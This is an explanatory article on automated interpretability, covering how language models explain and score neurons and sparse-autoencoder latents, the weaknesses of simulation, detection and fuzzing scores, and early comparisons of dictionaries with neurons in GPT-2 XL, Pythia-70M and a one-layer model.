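# How interpretable are neurons and dictionary features? What large-scale automated scoring has found

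## Neurons, learned dictionaries and how explanations are scored

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe what the internal units of other language models respond to, and to test those descriptions. A large model has too many units for people to inspect one by one, so since 2023 researchers have had one model write a short explanation of each unit (say, "names of months") and another check how well the explanation predicts when the unit is active. These scores are now standard evidence in a disagreement about which units are worth explaining. The main candidates are neurons, which are built into the model, and latents, which researchers extract afterwards with a second network because many neurons seemed to have no single meaning. Latents have usually scored higher, though by 2026 several groups had found reasons to doubt how much that difference proves.

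### What a neuron computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, each token has a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. Each layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately.

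The MLP block multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. A neuron is one entry of the hidden vector. Its activation is a single number for each token, and is large when the incoming vector lines up with the neuron's input weights. The block then adds the neuron's output weights, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream. In GPT-2 the activation is either positive or close to zero. Llama and Qwen models use a gated variant that multiplies two quantities computed from the incoming vector, so the activation can also be strongly negative. The positive and negative sides are called the neuron's poles, and they can have different meanings.

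The individual entries of an MLP block's hidden vector are worth examining because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. With a word embedding (the vector that stands for a token on entry), one could multiply the vector by any invertible matrix, undo the change in the next layer's weights, and have exactly the same model, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something. The hidden vector doesn't allow this. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis.

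This distinction affects which comparisons are fair. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work compared dictionaries with the block's output, after the second matrix, where the coordinates have no privileged status. To reproduce a model's choice between singular and plural verbs, they needed about 100 times as many output coordinates as neurons.

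### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that neurons correspond to concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and no short phrase describes it well.

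The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A 500-dimensional space can hold only 500 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. If a network gives each concept its own direction and the directions overlap slightly, it can store more concepts than it has neurons, and each neuron then takes part in many concepts. The overlap causes interference, because an active concept looks like faint activity in concepts with overlapping directions. Interference is a small problem when each concept is rare, since overlapping concepts then seldom occur together.

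Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in a toy network that they trained to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were nearly always present, but it kept all five when they were rare, arranging their directions like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength along one direction also produces a value of 0.31 along each adjacent one. A negative offset followed by a ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero) can remove this interference. How well these results carry over to full-sized language models is much less certain.

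A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the network predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The same team had tried to get neurons with single meanings by training models without superposition. They found that this didn't work, and turned to decomposing ordinary models after training.

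### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are rare and have their own directions, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. The task is to write each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions, the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer, and so did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the equations are:

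Encoder: z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the model's activation vector on one token, such as the hidden vector of an MLP block or the residual stream. The encoder matrix E turns it into a longer vector z. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of the decoder matrix D is that latent's direction. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. The first term of the loss measures the difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. The second adds up the activations of all latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant λ sets the strength of this penalty.

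A dictionary's size, or width, is its number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. It is typically in the tens.

The loss penalises a stand-in for L0 because L0 is a count and gives training no gradient. This penalty pushes every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. Training could also lower it by shrinking z and enlarging D, without making z any sparser. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of D's columns, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains. Later designs impose sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latents on each token and zeroes the others, which fixes L0 at k and makes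 the penalty unnecessary. A JumpReLU autoencoder zeroes any latent below a learned threshold and penalises L0 itself, using an approximate gradient.

None of these losses rewards latents for being meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly and have no interesting structure. Whether latents are interpretable therefore has to be tested separately.

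### From activations to an explanation

A neuron and a latent both produce one number per token, so the same test works for either. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test for neurons, and later studies have mostly kept its three steps. First, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record where the neuron or latent is active. Then they show some of the activating texts to an explainer, a language model that writes a short description of what those texts have in common. Finally, a scorer, which may be the same language model, uses the description to predict how the neuron or latent behaves on other texts.

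Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran the procedure on dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens. For each latent, they gave the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B) 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with delimiters around the active tokens.

An explanation's score depends on every step, so a low score can mean a messy unit, a poor explainer or a weak scorer. Even the choice of excerpts matters. For one latent, an explainer shown only the strongest activations described the concept of a buffer as something that separates or protects. Excerpts from the whole range of activations added colloquial uses like "buff" and "Buffy", and the broader description raised the two accuracy scores that Paulo and colleagues used from 0.80 and 0.74 to 0.95 and 0.93. For another latent, the strongest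 excerpts were plainly about food and led to an explanation that scored 0.89 on both measures, but the wider sample produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored barely above chance.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues' own measure is the simulation score. The scorer reads the explanation and a text and predicts an activation for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predicted ones p, over all tokens of all test texts together:

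r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

where ā and p̄ are the averages. Take six tokens with true activations (0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0) and predictions (0, 0, 6, 0, 3, 0). The averages are 1.33 and 1.5, the numerator is 36, the denominator is about 41, and the score is about 0.88. Predicting 6 instead of 8 costs nothing here, because correlation ignores scale. The whole loss comes from the false alarm on the fifth token. Missing the position is far worse: predictions of (0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0), which have the right text and the wrong token, score −0.2.

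Atkinson and Feucht (2024) observe in *Automated Interpretability* that most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text contains few activations to predict. Many studies have therefore used top-and-random scoring, which mixes the texts that activate a unit most strongly with random ones. This method tends to score over-broad explanations too highly.

Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama costs about $3,600 with the cheapest form of simulation, compared with $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing.

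Detection is an easier task because the scorer doesn't have to find the right token. It reads the explanation and several whole texts, then judges whether the unit is active anywhere in each text. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive texts. If the scorer accepts 70 of 100 active texts and rejects 82 of 100 inactive ones, the explanation gets (0.70 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.76. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a score of this kind in SAEBench, a benchmark suite for dictionaries, where a second model predicts whether a latent will fire.

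Fuzzing tests an explanation at the level of individual tokens. The scorer is given texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The marked tokens activate the unit in the correct items but not in the others. The score is again balanced accuracy.

Intervention scoring, also from Paulo and colleagues, tests a description of how a unit affects the model's output. Researchers alter the unit's activation while the model writes, then measure how much more probability a scorer assigns to the description when it reads the altered text instead of normal text. Comparisons are fair only between interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes the output monotonous and therefore easy to describe.

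### What chance looks like

A simulation score of 0.6 is much better than a detection score of 0.6, because the first is a correlation and the second is a balanced accuracy. Guessing has an expected score of 0 on simulation and 0.5 on detection. If a scorer is right on 60 of 100 active texts and 60 of 100 inactive ones, its detection score is 0.6, but the correlation between its answers and the truth is only 0.2. Plain accuracy is even harder to interpret when the two kinds of text are not equally common. EleutherAI, the research group that released an open-source version of the pipeline in July 2024, used 50 active and 20 inactive texts per latent for detection. Answering "active" every time on that set would give a plain accuracy of 0.71 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

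In experiments, wrong explanations score close to these values. When Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer random explanations, the median score was 0.51 for both fuzzing and detection. The middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.45 to 0.57, so a single latent that scores 0.57 may have done so by chance. For simulation, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.331 with the real explanations of 49 GPT-2 latents, and 0.013 after shuffling the explanations.

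A poor explanation can still score far above chance. Gao and colleagues describe a unit from the 2023 neuron work that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" received a high simulation score. The accuracy scores have the same weakness whenever the inactive texts are a random sample. Suppose a latent fires on one text in 1,000, and its explanation fits all of those texts plus an equal number on which the latent is silent. Half of the explanation's positive predictions are wrong, but it wrongly matches only about one inactive text in 1,000, so a scorer that applied it without error would give it a detection score above 0.999.

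*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics for this problem by taking a correct set of labels and adding as many false positives as there were true positives, which should lower the score. Plain correlation dropped for 99.9% of units, but balanced accuracy dropped noticeably for only 54%, and correlation on top-activating and random texts for only 60%.

Chen found a different leak in fuzzing. In 1,001 runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their explanations, the wrongly marked texts carry 3.6 marks on average and the correctly marked ones 1.9. A rule that only counts marks, given how many the wrongly marked texts carry, scores 0.969 without any explanation, while the language models that did the scoring reached 0.838. This seems to seriously undermine the absolute level of fuzzing scores, but it probably affects rankings less.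 When Chen rebuilt the texts so that both kinds carried the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to 0.499, while the score from the Llama model he retested hardly changed.

### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed several scores for the same 800 explanations, all from a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, and compared the rankings with Spearman correlation (1 for identical order, 0 for unrelated). Fuzzing agrees fairly well with both simulation (0.75) and detection (0.73), but detection and simulation agree less well with each other (0.44). A weak simulator may explain part of that gap. On a subset of 100 explanations, replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised the correlation between detection and simulation from 0.31 to 0.38, but most of the gap remained.

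Individual cases suggest why. One latent fires on the word "is" in sentences like "This is needed because…", and its explanation describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. That is specific enough to recognise a marked "is", so fuzzing gives 0.90, but too vague to identify the sentences that activate the latent, so detection gives 0.43, below chance. Another latent fires on parts of web addresses that contain query parameters. Its fuzzing score is 0.97, because telling a marked link from other marked text is easy, but its simulation score is 0.19, because the scorer must predict which pieces of the address activate it. A study that reports only one of these scores could rank such latents near the top or near the bottom, depending on which score it used.

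To check automated scores against human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations, using about 700 texts in all. The four-point scale ran from unrelated to the text to a full account of the active tokens. Fuzzing scores correlated most closely with the human ratings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 explanations, those differences could easily be noise.

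## GPT-2 XL: explanations for all 307,200 neurons

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published their method and its first large application in May 2023. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to explain and score every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. They also released the explanations, scores and activations, which let other groups retest the same neurons.

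### How GPT-4 explained and scored a neuron

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on any token. (Atkinson and Feucht give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.) GPT-4 received the excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

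GPT-4 also did the scoring. It read the description and a new excerpt, then assigned a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10 for every token. The predicted activation was the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities, so 70% on 0 and 30% on 10 gives 3. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt from the OpenAI work that produces the predictions for a whole excerpt in one pass.

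The team calculated the top-and-random score on five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. A description as broad as "nouns" loses points on this mix because it predicts activity where the neuron is inactive. The team also calculated random-only scores, which were lower. These better reflect how a neuron behaves on ordinary text, and they are a harder test for a polysemantic neuron because a description of its strongest meaning can score well on the top excerpts while missing everything else that activates it.

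Both scores are correlations, and a description could predict a neuron's activations well yet miss the part that matters for the model's output. To check this, the team replaced the neuron's true activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(mean)

D(predicted) is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the altered model's output and the original output. D(mean) is the same quantity when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. Perfect predictions get a score of 1, and predictions that do no better than the average activation get 0. This test took too much compute to run on every neuron, but Atkinson and Feucht report that the team found correlation to be a reasonable substitute. The team also confirmed that people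 prefer higher-scoring explanations.

### Most scores were low

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024), which reused the released activations, reports an average score of 0.15. The score is a correlation, and its square is the share of a neuron's variance that the prediction can account for after rescaling, which is about 2% at the average score. In announcing the explanations, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly.

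A small number of neurons scored much higher. OpenAI counted more than 1,000 with a score of at least 0.8, or about a third of a percent of the total. The actual number seems to be about 1,700, or 0.55%, according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). The two counts are compatible, since Lee and colleagues found that the top 1,000 neurons all score between 0.83 and 0.98.

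Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the project, gives a third figure in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He writes that the project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That would be about 5,200 neurons, three times as many as reached 0.8. He doesn't name the measure, but a top-and-random score of about 0.7 would fit, because Atkinson and Feucht report that 0.718 is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of the neurons.

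OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting, but it also found neurons with subtler behaviour, some of which Pichat and colleagues list. One fires on "had" when the sentence describes how things could have gone differently. Another fires when a sequence breaks its pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5, and a third fires when the next word is likely to be "from".

Chen illustrates how little the typical explanation contributed by comparing GPT-4's stored predictions with a baseline that ignores the explanation. The baseline predicts 1 for every token in the five top excerpts and 0 for every other token. On 400 neurons from the release, it has an average score of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, and it scores higher than GPT-4 on 287 of them. For most of these neurons, then, GPT-4's explanation was less useful than knowing which excerpts were the top ones. The comparison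 isn't fair, because GPT-4 didn't have that information, but a good explanation should help a scorer recognise the top excerpts and then find the right tokens within them.

### What raised and lowered the scores

The average score rose slowly as the explainer became more capable. Lee and colleagues later found that the format of the prompt could matter as much as the model. They generated new explanations for random neurons from all 48 layers and scored them with a weaker scorer, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 explanations averaged 0.096 and GPT-4 explanations 0.121. The GPT-3.5 average rose to 0.125 when the prompt showed plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, instead of a number next to every token. The new format did not significantly change the GPT-4 average.

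Pichat and colleagues report that showing the explainer more excerpts hardly helped, and that including weaker activations lowered the score. This probably reflects the test as much as the explainer, because half the test excerpts came from the top of the neuron's activation range.

Revising the explanations helped. The team asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to its explanation, ran them through GPT-2, and had GPT-4 rewrite the explanation based on the activations. GPT-4's explanations were often too broad, naming a general category when the neuron responded to a narrower one, and this process addresses that fault.

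Explanations written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, but still low. The scoring model may have lowered both sets of scores. Larger models were better at predicting activations from an explanation, but even the best did this worse than people.

Scores fell sharply as models got larger, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Training models with different activation functions raised the scores, which suggests that interpretability depends partly on design choices. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for the gain or for any loss in performance.

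The largest improvement came from giving up on individual neurons. A layer's hidden vector h can also be read along any direction v, which gives each token the activation v · h, a weighted sum of the neurons. The team searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain well:

1. Start from a random direction and record its activations.
2. Have GPT-4 explain the direction and predict its activations from the explanation.
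3. Hold the predictions fixed and adjust v to raise their correlation with v · h.
4. Write a new explanation for the adjusted direction and repeat.

The third step works because the correlation is a smooth function of v as long as the predictions don't change. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

This comparison favours the directions, because the search optimised them, but not the neurons, for the score. A layer with 6,400 neurons has an enormous number of possible directions, so the search could pick out those that are easy for GPT-4 to describe. The result shows that explainable directions exist in layer 10, but not that they are the ones GPT-2 uses or that a set of them could account for everything the layer does.

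### Messy neurons or missed explanations

A neuron may score 0.15 because it has no simple meaning, or because it has one that GPT-4's explanation missed. OpenAI suggested that neurons might be polysemantic or represent concepts that people have no words for, but it also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 failed to explain. Lee and colleagues also attribute low scores partly to the neurons and partly to the method.

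Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real neuron, so the team also wrote 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with known explanations. Lee and colleagues had models explain each puzzle three times and compared their explanations with the known ones, using the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. GPT-4 averaged 0.856 with the original prompt and 0.866 with the best new prompt. GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.841 to 0.851.

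These numbers are hard to interpret because this kind of similarity is high even for loosely related phrases. GPT-3.5's explanations had a similarity of 0.817 to GPT-4's for random neurons, where the explanations are mostly poor, and 0.882 for the top 1,000 neurons. GPT-4's answers to the puzzles fall between these two values, so GPT-4 probably missed some of them, even though every puzzle had a simple answer. But the puzzles can't show how often GPT-4 misses the meaning of a real neuron, because there are only 19 and the team wrote them to be interesting.

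Some of the loss also came from the scorer. Chen gave GPT-4's original explanations for the 400 neurons to a different model, Jev, and the average score rose from 0.160 to 0.197. It dropped to 0.017 when the explanations were shuffled, so Jev was using the text. Lee and colleagues found a larger gap between scores and human opinion. They had GPT-4 explain neurons that had originally scored above 0.35 again, using the original prompt. The new explanations averaged 0.23 with the weaker scorer, but five of the team, who looked at the activations, gave explanations of such neurons an average of 4.4 out of 5. Either the scorer was too weak to use good explanations or the raters were too easily satisfied, and probably both.

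Better scorers, better prompts and human explainers changed the average score by only hundredths in the experiments that report figures, much less than the gap to a good score, so the neurons still look hard to interpret. The direction search is the best evidence that GPT-4's limitations don't fully account for the low scores. The same method reached 0.718 in layer 10, where neurons averaged 0.147, so GPT-4 can describe at least some of what that layer represents. But the search may have avoided directions that are hard to describe, so some neurons could still have a single meaning that is difficult to put into words.

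The 2023 results therefore give a rough lower bound on the share of neurons that a short description fits, but are much weaker evidence of how high that share could be. Cammarata has since changed his mind about the upper limit and now argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main function.

### Testing the most confident explanations

A high score could also be misleading. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8, and read each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on every input that fits the description and on no others.

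They tested each half of the claim separately. To find inputs that fit a description but do not activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by the description and put each into a sentence. To find inputs that activate the neuron but do not fit the description, they searched a large corpus for text that activates it and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description applied. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

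Of the inputs that fit the explanation, 64% activated the neuron (precision). Of the inputs that activated the neuron, 50% fit the explanation (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56, while pairing neurons with random explanations gave 0. The original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the scores on this test, so they didn't help identify the better explanations. But all 300 neurons had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect. The test is also stricter than OpenAI's claim that these explanations cover most of a neuron's strongest activations, because it counts any activation above zero.

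GPT-4 explained one neuron as "days of the week", but it also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the word "on", and it doesn't fire on some days that appear without "on" before them. The neuron seems to respond to a grammatical pattern that days of the week happen to fit. Another neuron, supposedly for small or minor changes, is about as active on "drastic" and "enormous" as on "negligible" and "tiny". A better description might well exist for both neurons. But of 100 explanations with errors of this kind, at least 6 involved opposites, and in most of the others the neuron was responding to something coherent but unrelated to its explanation, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

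Top-and-random scoring can easily miss such faults. Huang and colleagues point out that if a neuron fires only on "2000", an explanation covering both "2000" and "2001" will almost always get a perfect score, because "2001" rarely appears in five random excerpts.

Vague wording adds to the problem. More than 30% of all GPT-4 explanations contain the phrase "related to". It isn't clear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. Explanations about the form of words, such as spelling, leave less room for interpretation. Their precision was 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

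Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons for the concepts in their explanations. They gave GPT-2 XL tasks that depend on one concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They recorded a neuron's activation on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, then inserted that activation while the model processed the original sentence. If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001.

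They ran tests of this kind for common concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and people's names, which together cover 27% of all explanations. Since one neuron might have little influence alone, they swapped groups of neurons from a layer, from the top 1% up to the whole layer. They chose the groups by GPT-4's confidence that the concept explains the neuron, at random, or by how well each neuron's activations separated words for the concept from other words in the test sentences.

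On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random ones. Those chosen for number tasks had more effect than random neurons, but far less than neurons chosen by activation. Activation-based selection used the test sentences themselves, so it is better seen as an upper limit than as a rival method. Even so, it shows that a layer contained neurons much better suited to the tasks than those chosen from the explanations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the best-matching activations accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. That is still about 1,300 neurons, and no single-neuron swap changed the answer as predicted on any task tested.

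These interventions test a stronger claim than GPT-4's explanations were meant to make, since the explanations only describe which text activates a neuron. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron active on full stops could be preparing for a capital letter or counting sentences, and that the method can't distinguish these. A neuron can also respond to years but have little influence on an arithmetic task because hundreds of others carry the same information. The observational errors are harder to excuse, because the explanations were meant to predict activations.

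Huang and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are probably the wrong unit to explain, but one of their results supports this less clearly than the rest. They trained simple linear classifiers to detect a concept from the activations of one or more neurons, chosen either using GPT-4's explanations or at random. With one neuron, the F1 score was 0.60 for a neuron chosen using explanations and 0.29 for one chosen at random. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. Information about a concept is evidently spread so widely that almost any 16 neurons in a layer can be used to detect it. This doesn't show that some other set of directions would be easier to explain. Researchers began to test that with dictionaries in 2023.

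## The first dictionaries compared with neurons, in two small models

Two groups ran that test in 2023, on models much smaller than GPT-2 XL. Hoagy Cunningham's group used Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers and 70 million parameters, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a one-layer model. Both reported that latents were easier to explain than neurons, and later papers often cite the two results together. The Anthropic result is better evidence, because most of the published Pythia comparisons are between latents and something other than neurons.

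### Latents and neurons in Pythia-70M

Cunningham published the first scores in a post, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023), which covers one MLP block and one point in the residual stream. The MLP dictionary had as many latents as there were neurons (2,048), so the latents had no advantage in number.

The scoring followed Bills and colleagues closely, including the mix of five top and five random excerpts. But Cunningham ranked the 50,000 excerpts by a unit's average activation, and used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 as the scorer because OpenAI's public interface to GPT-4 didn't return the token probabilities needed for simulation.

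The post compares latents with neurons, random directions, and the directions from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most. ICA looks for directions whose activations are as statistically independent of one another as possible. Cunningham scored between 40 and 150 units for each method.

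In the MLP block, latents scored higher than neurons and random directions on the top-and-random measure. PCA and ICA did no better than neurons overall, although roughly the first 30 principal components were highly interpretable. The post plots the averages with 95% confidence intervals but doesn't give their exact values.

A fairly clean latent can still get a modest score. GPT-4 described one latent as the dollar sign in financial data, and this explanation scored 0.38. In one of the latent's top excerpts, its activation is 5.5 on "£", 3.7 on "€" and 4.9 on "$". An explanation that covered currency symbols in general would probably have scored higher.

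### The learned direction and the threshold

Each latent has a learned encoder bias as well as a direction. The bias is almost always negative, so the latent stays at zero until the activation along its direction passes a threshold. For example, if the values along a direction on four tokens are 0.6, 0.2, 4.0 and 0.8, a bias of −1 followed by a ReLU turns them into 0, 0, 3.0 and 0. This removes the weak activity, which may be interference from other concepts, and leaves a pattern that is much easier to describe. Latents might therefore have outscored neurons only because of this thresholding.

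Cunningham tested whether latents score higher because of their bias, which acts as a threshold. Without it, latents still scored well above neurons and random directions on the mix of top and random excerpts. Giving neurons and random directions a ReLU and a negative bias of similar relative size did not noticeably improve their scores on that mix. The latents' advantage there therefore seems to come mostly from the learned direction, with little from the threshold.

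The results were different on the random excerpts alone. Removing the bias from latents made their explanations almost useless for predicting activations, while adding a bias to neurons and random directions improved their scores slightly at most. So a learned direction needs a threshold for its explanation to work on ordinary text, but a threshold does little for an arbitrary direction.

The bias matters a lot on random text but little on the mixture. Cunningham's explanation is that it has two opposite effects on the mixed score. It removes noise, which makes activations within an excerpt easier to predict, but it also makes the random excerpts harder to tell apart from the top ones. This is because the test only uses random excerpts on which the unit's activation varies, and a latent with a threshold is inactive on most text. The random excerpts that remain contain something the latent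 responds to, so they resemble its top excerpts.

In the paper that followed, Cunningham and colleagues tried another version of this control. They allowed PCA and ICA only a fixed number of active directions per token, equal to the average number of active latents in a comparable dictionary. This closed only a small part of the gap, which again suggests that thresholding isn't the main reason latents scored higher.

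### How top-and-random scoring can mislead

In the post's test on the residual stream at layer 2, latents scored no higher than the stream's coordinates (the individual entries of the vector) on a mixture of top and random excerpts. But when Cunningham scored the two kinds of excerpt separately, latents beat the coordinates and every other baseline on both.

This reversal is possible because the simulation score is one correlation over all the tokens of all the excerpts. A scorer can raise it by predicting which excerpts have high activations, as well as by predicting which tokens within them do. Some residual coordinates stay high throughout a passage. One kind is active in text made up mostly of numbers, and GPT-4 gives it an explanation like "numeric values, sequences, and lists". With that explanation, the scorer can predict high activations for every token of a number-heavy excerpt and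 low ones elsewhere, which gets the difference between excerpts right even if it can't predict how activations vary within each one.

An invented example with two texts of four tokens each shows how large the effect can be:

| Unit | Text | True activations | Predicted activations | Correlation within the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | Top | 8, 10, 8, 10 | 8, 8, 10, 10 | 0 |
| Coordinate | Random | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0 |
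| Latent | Top | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 8, 0, 8 | 0.58 |
| Latent | Random | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0, 8, 0, 8 | 0.58 |

The coordinate's explanation predicts none of the variation within either text, but it scores 0.94 over all eight tokens. This is because the coordinate averages 9 in one text and 1 in the other, and that difference makes up 94% of its total variation. The latent's explanation identifies the right token in both texts, with one false positive in each, but scores only 0.52 over all eight tokens.

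Ranking excerpts by average activation probably made the problem worse, because it selects passages where a unit's activation is high throughout. The effect may be smaller for top-and-random scores in studies that, like OpenAI's, ranked excerpts by their highest single activation, but it can still raise the score of any unit that follows the topic of a passage.

The high score has some basis, because a coordinate that is high in passages full of numbers does carry information about the passage. Cunningham thought such units worth studying in their own right. But the score is poor evidence of whether anyone can explain what the unit does from one token to the next.

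### All six layers, but mostly without neurons

Cunningham and colleagues extended the comparison to the residual stream at all six layers, scoring 150 units per method at each layer. Their dictionaries had 1,024 latents for a 512-dimensional stream. With these new dictionaries, latents were ahead on the mixed score too, by a wide margin in the early layers. Their lead shrank with depth, until they were about level with ICA at layer 4 and barely ahead of the baselines at layer 5, the last.

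Like the post, the paper shows the averages and their 95% intervals only in a chart. It does print scores for the first five latents at layer 1, in the dictionary's arbitrary order: 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, which average 0.31. If their spread is typical, the 95% interval would be about ±0.05 for an average of 150 latents and about ±0.09 for an average of 40. Samples of this size can establish only large differences between averages.

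The team also repeated the scoring with random excerpts only. Scores fell for every method, but latents stayed ahead, especially in the early layers. The team thinks this test makes latents look less interpretable than they are, because five short random excerpts seldom contain a strong activation of a rare unit.

ICA, the best of the alternatives, ran on 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders, according to the team's comments on *Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable directions*, the post that announced the paper. It might have done better with more. ICA also can't find more directions than the space has dimensions, but that may not have affected these scores much, because dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones.

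A more important limitation is that the residual stream contains no neurons. Its coordinates are not a privileged basis, and the paper found them no more interpretable than random directions, though the earlier post had found them clearly better than random directions on the mixed score at layer 2. The main chart therefore shows that latents are more interpretable than residual stream directions chosen in other ways, but not that they are more interpretable than neurons.

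The paper compares latents with neurons in an appendix and calls the results a mixed success. Many latents were more interpretable than neurons, but many others never fired. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score. The early layers had fewer of these failures. The procedure skips any unit that varies on fewer than 20 of the 50,000 excerpts, so the average score covers only the latents that were still usable after training.

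### Anthropic's blinded comparison

Bricken and colleagues compared latents directly with neurons in a model with one attention block and one MLP block of 512 neurons. They trained the dictionaries on the hidden vector just after the ReLU, so latents and neurons described the same activations. Arora and colleagues' criticism that earlier work used the MLP block's output instead therefore doesn't apply here.

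The team concentrated on one dictionary of 4,096 latents. Before scoring, they removed 168 latents that never fired in 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. That left 3,636, or 89%.

They trusted human judgement more than any automatic metric, so one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated units without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. He formed an interpretation of each unit from the texts that activated it and from the output tokens it made more likely. The ratings then added up as follows:

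- 0 to 3 for confidence in the interpretation
- 0 to 5 for how well the active tokens fit it
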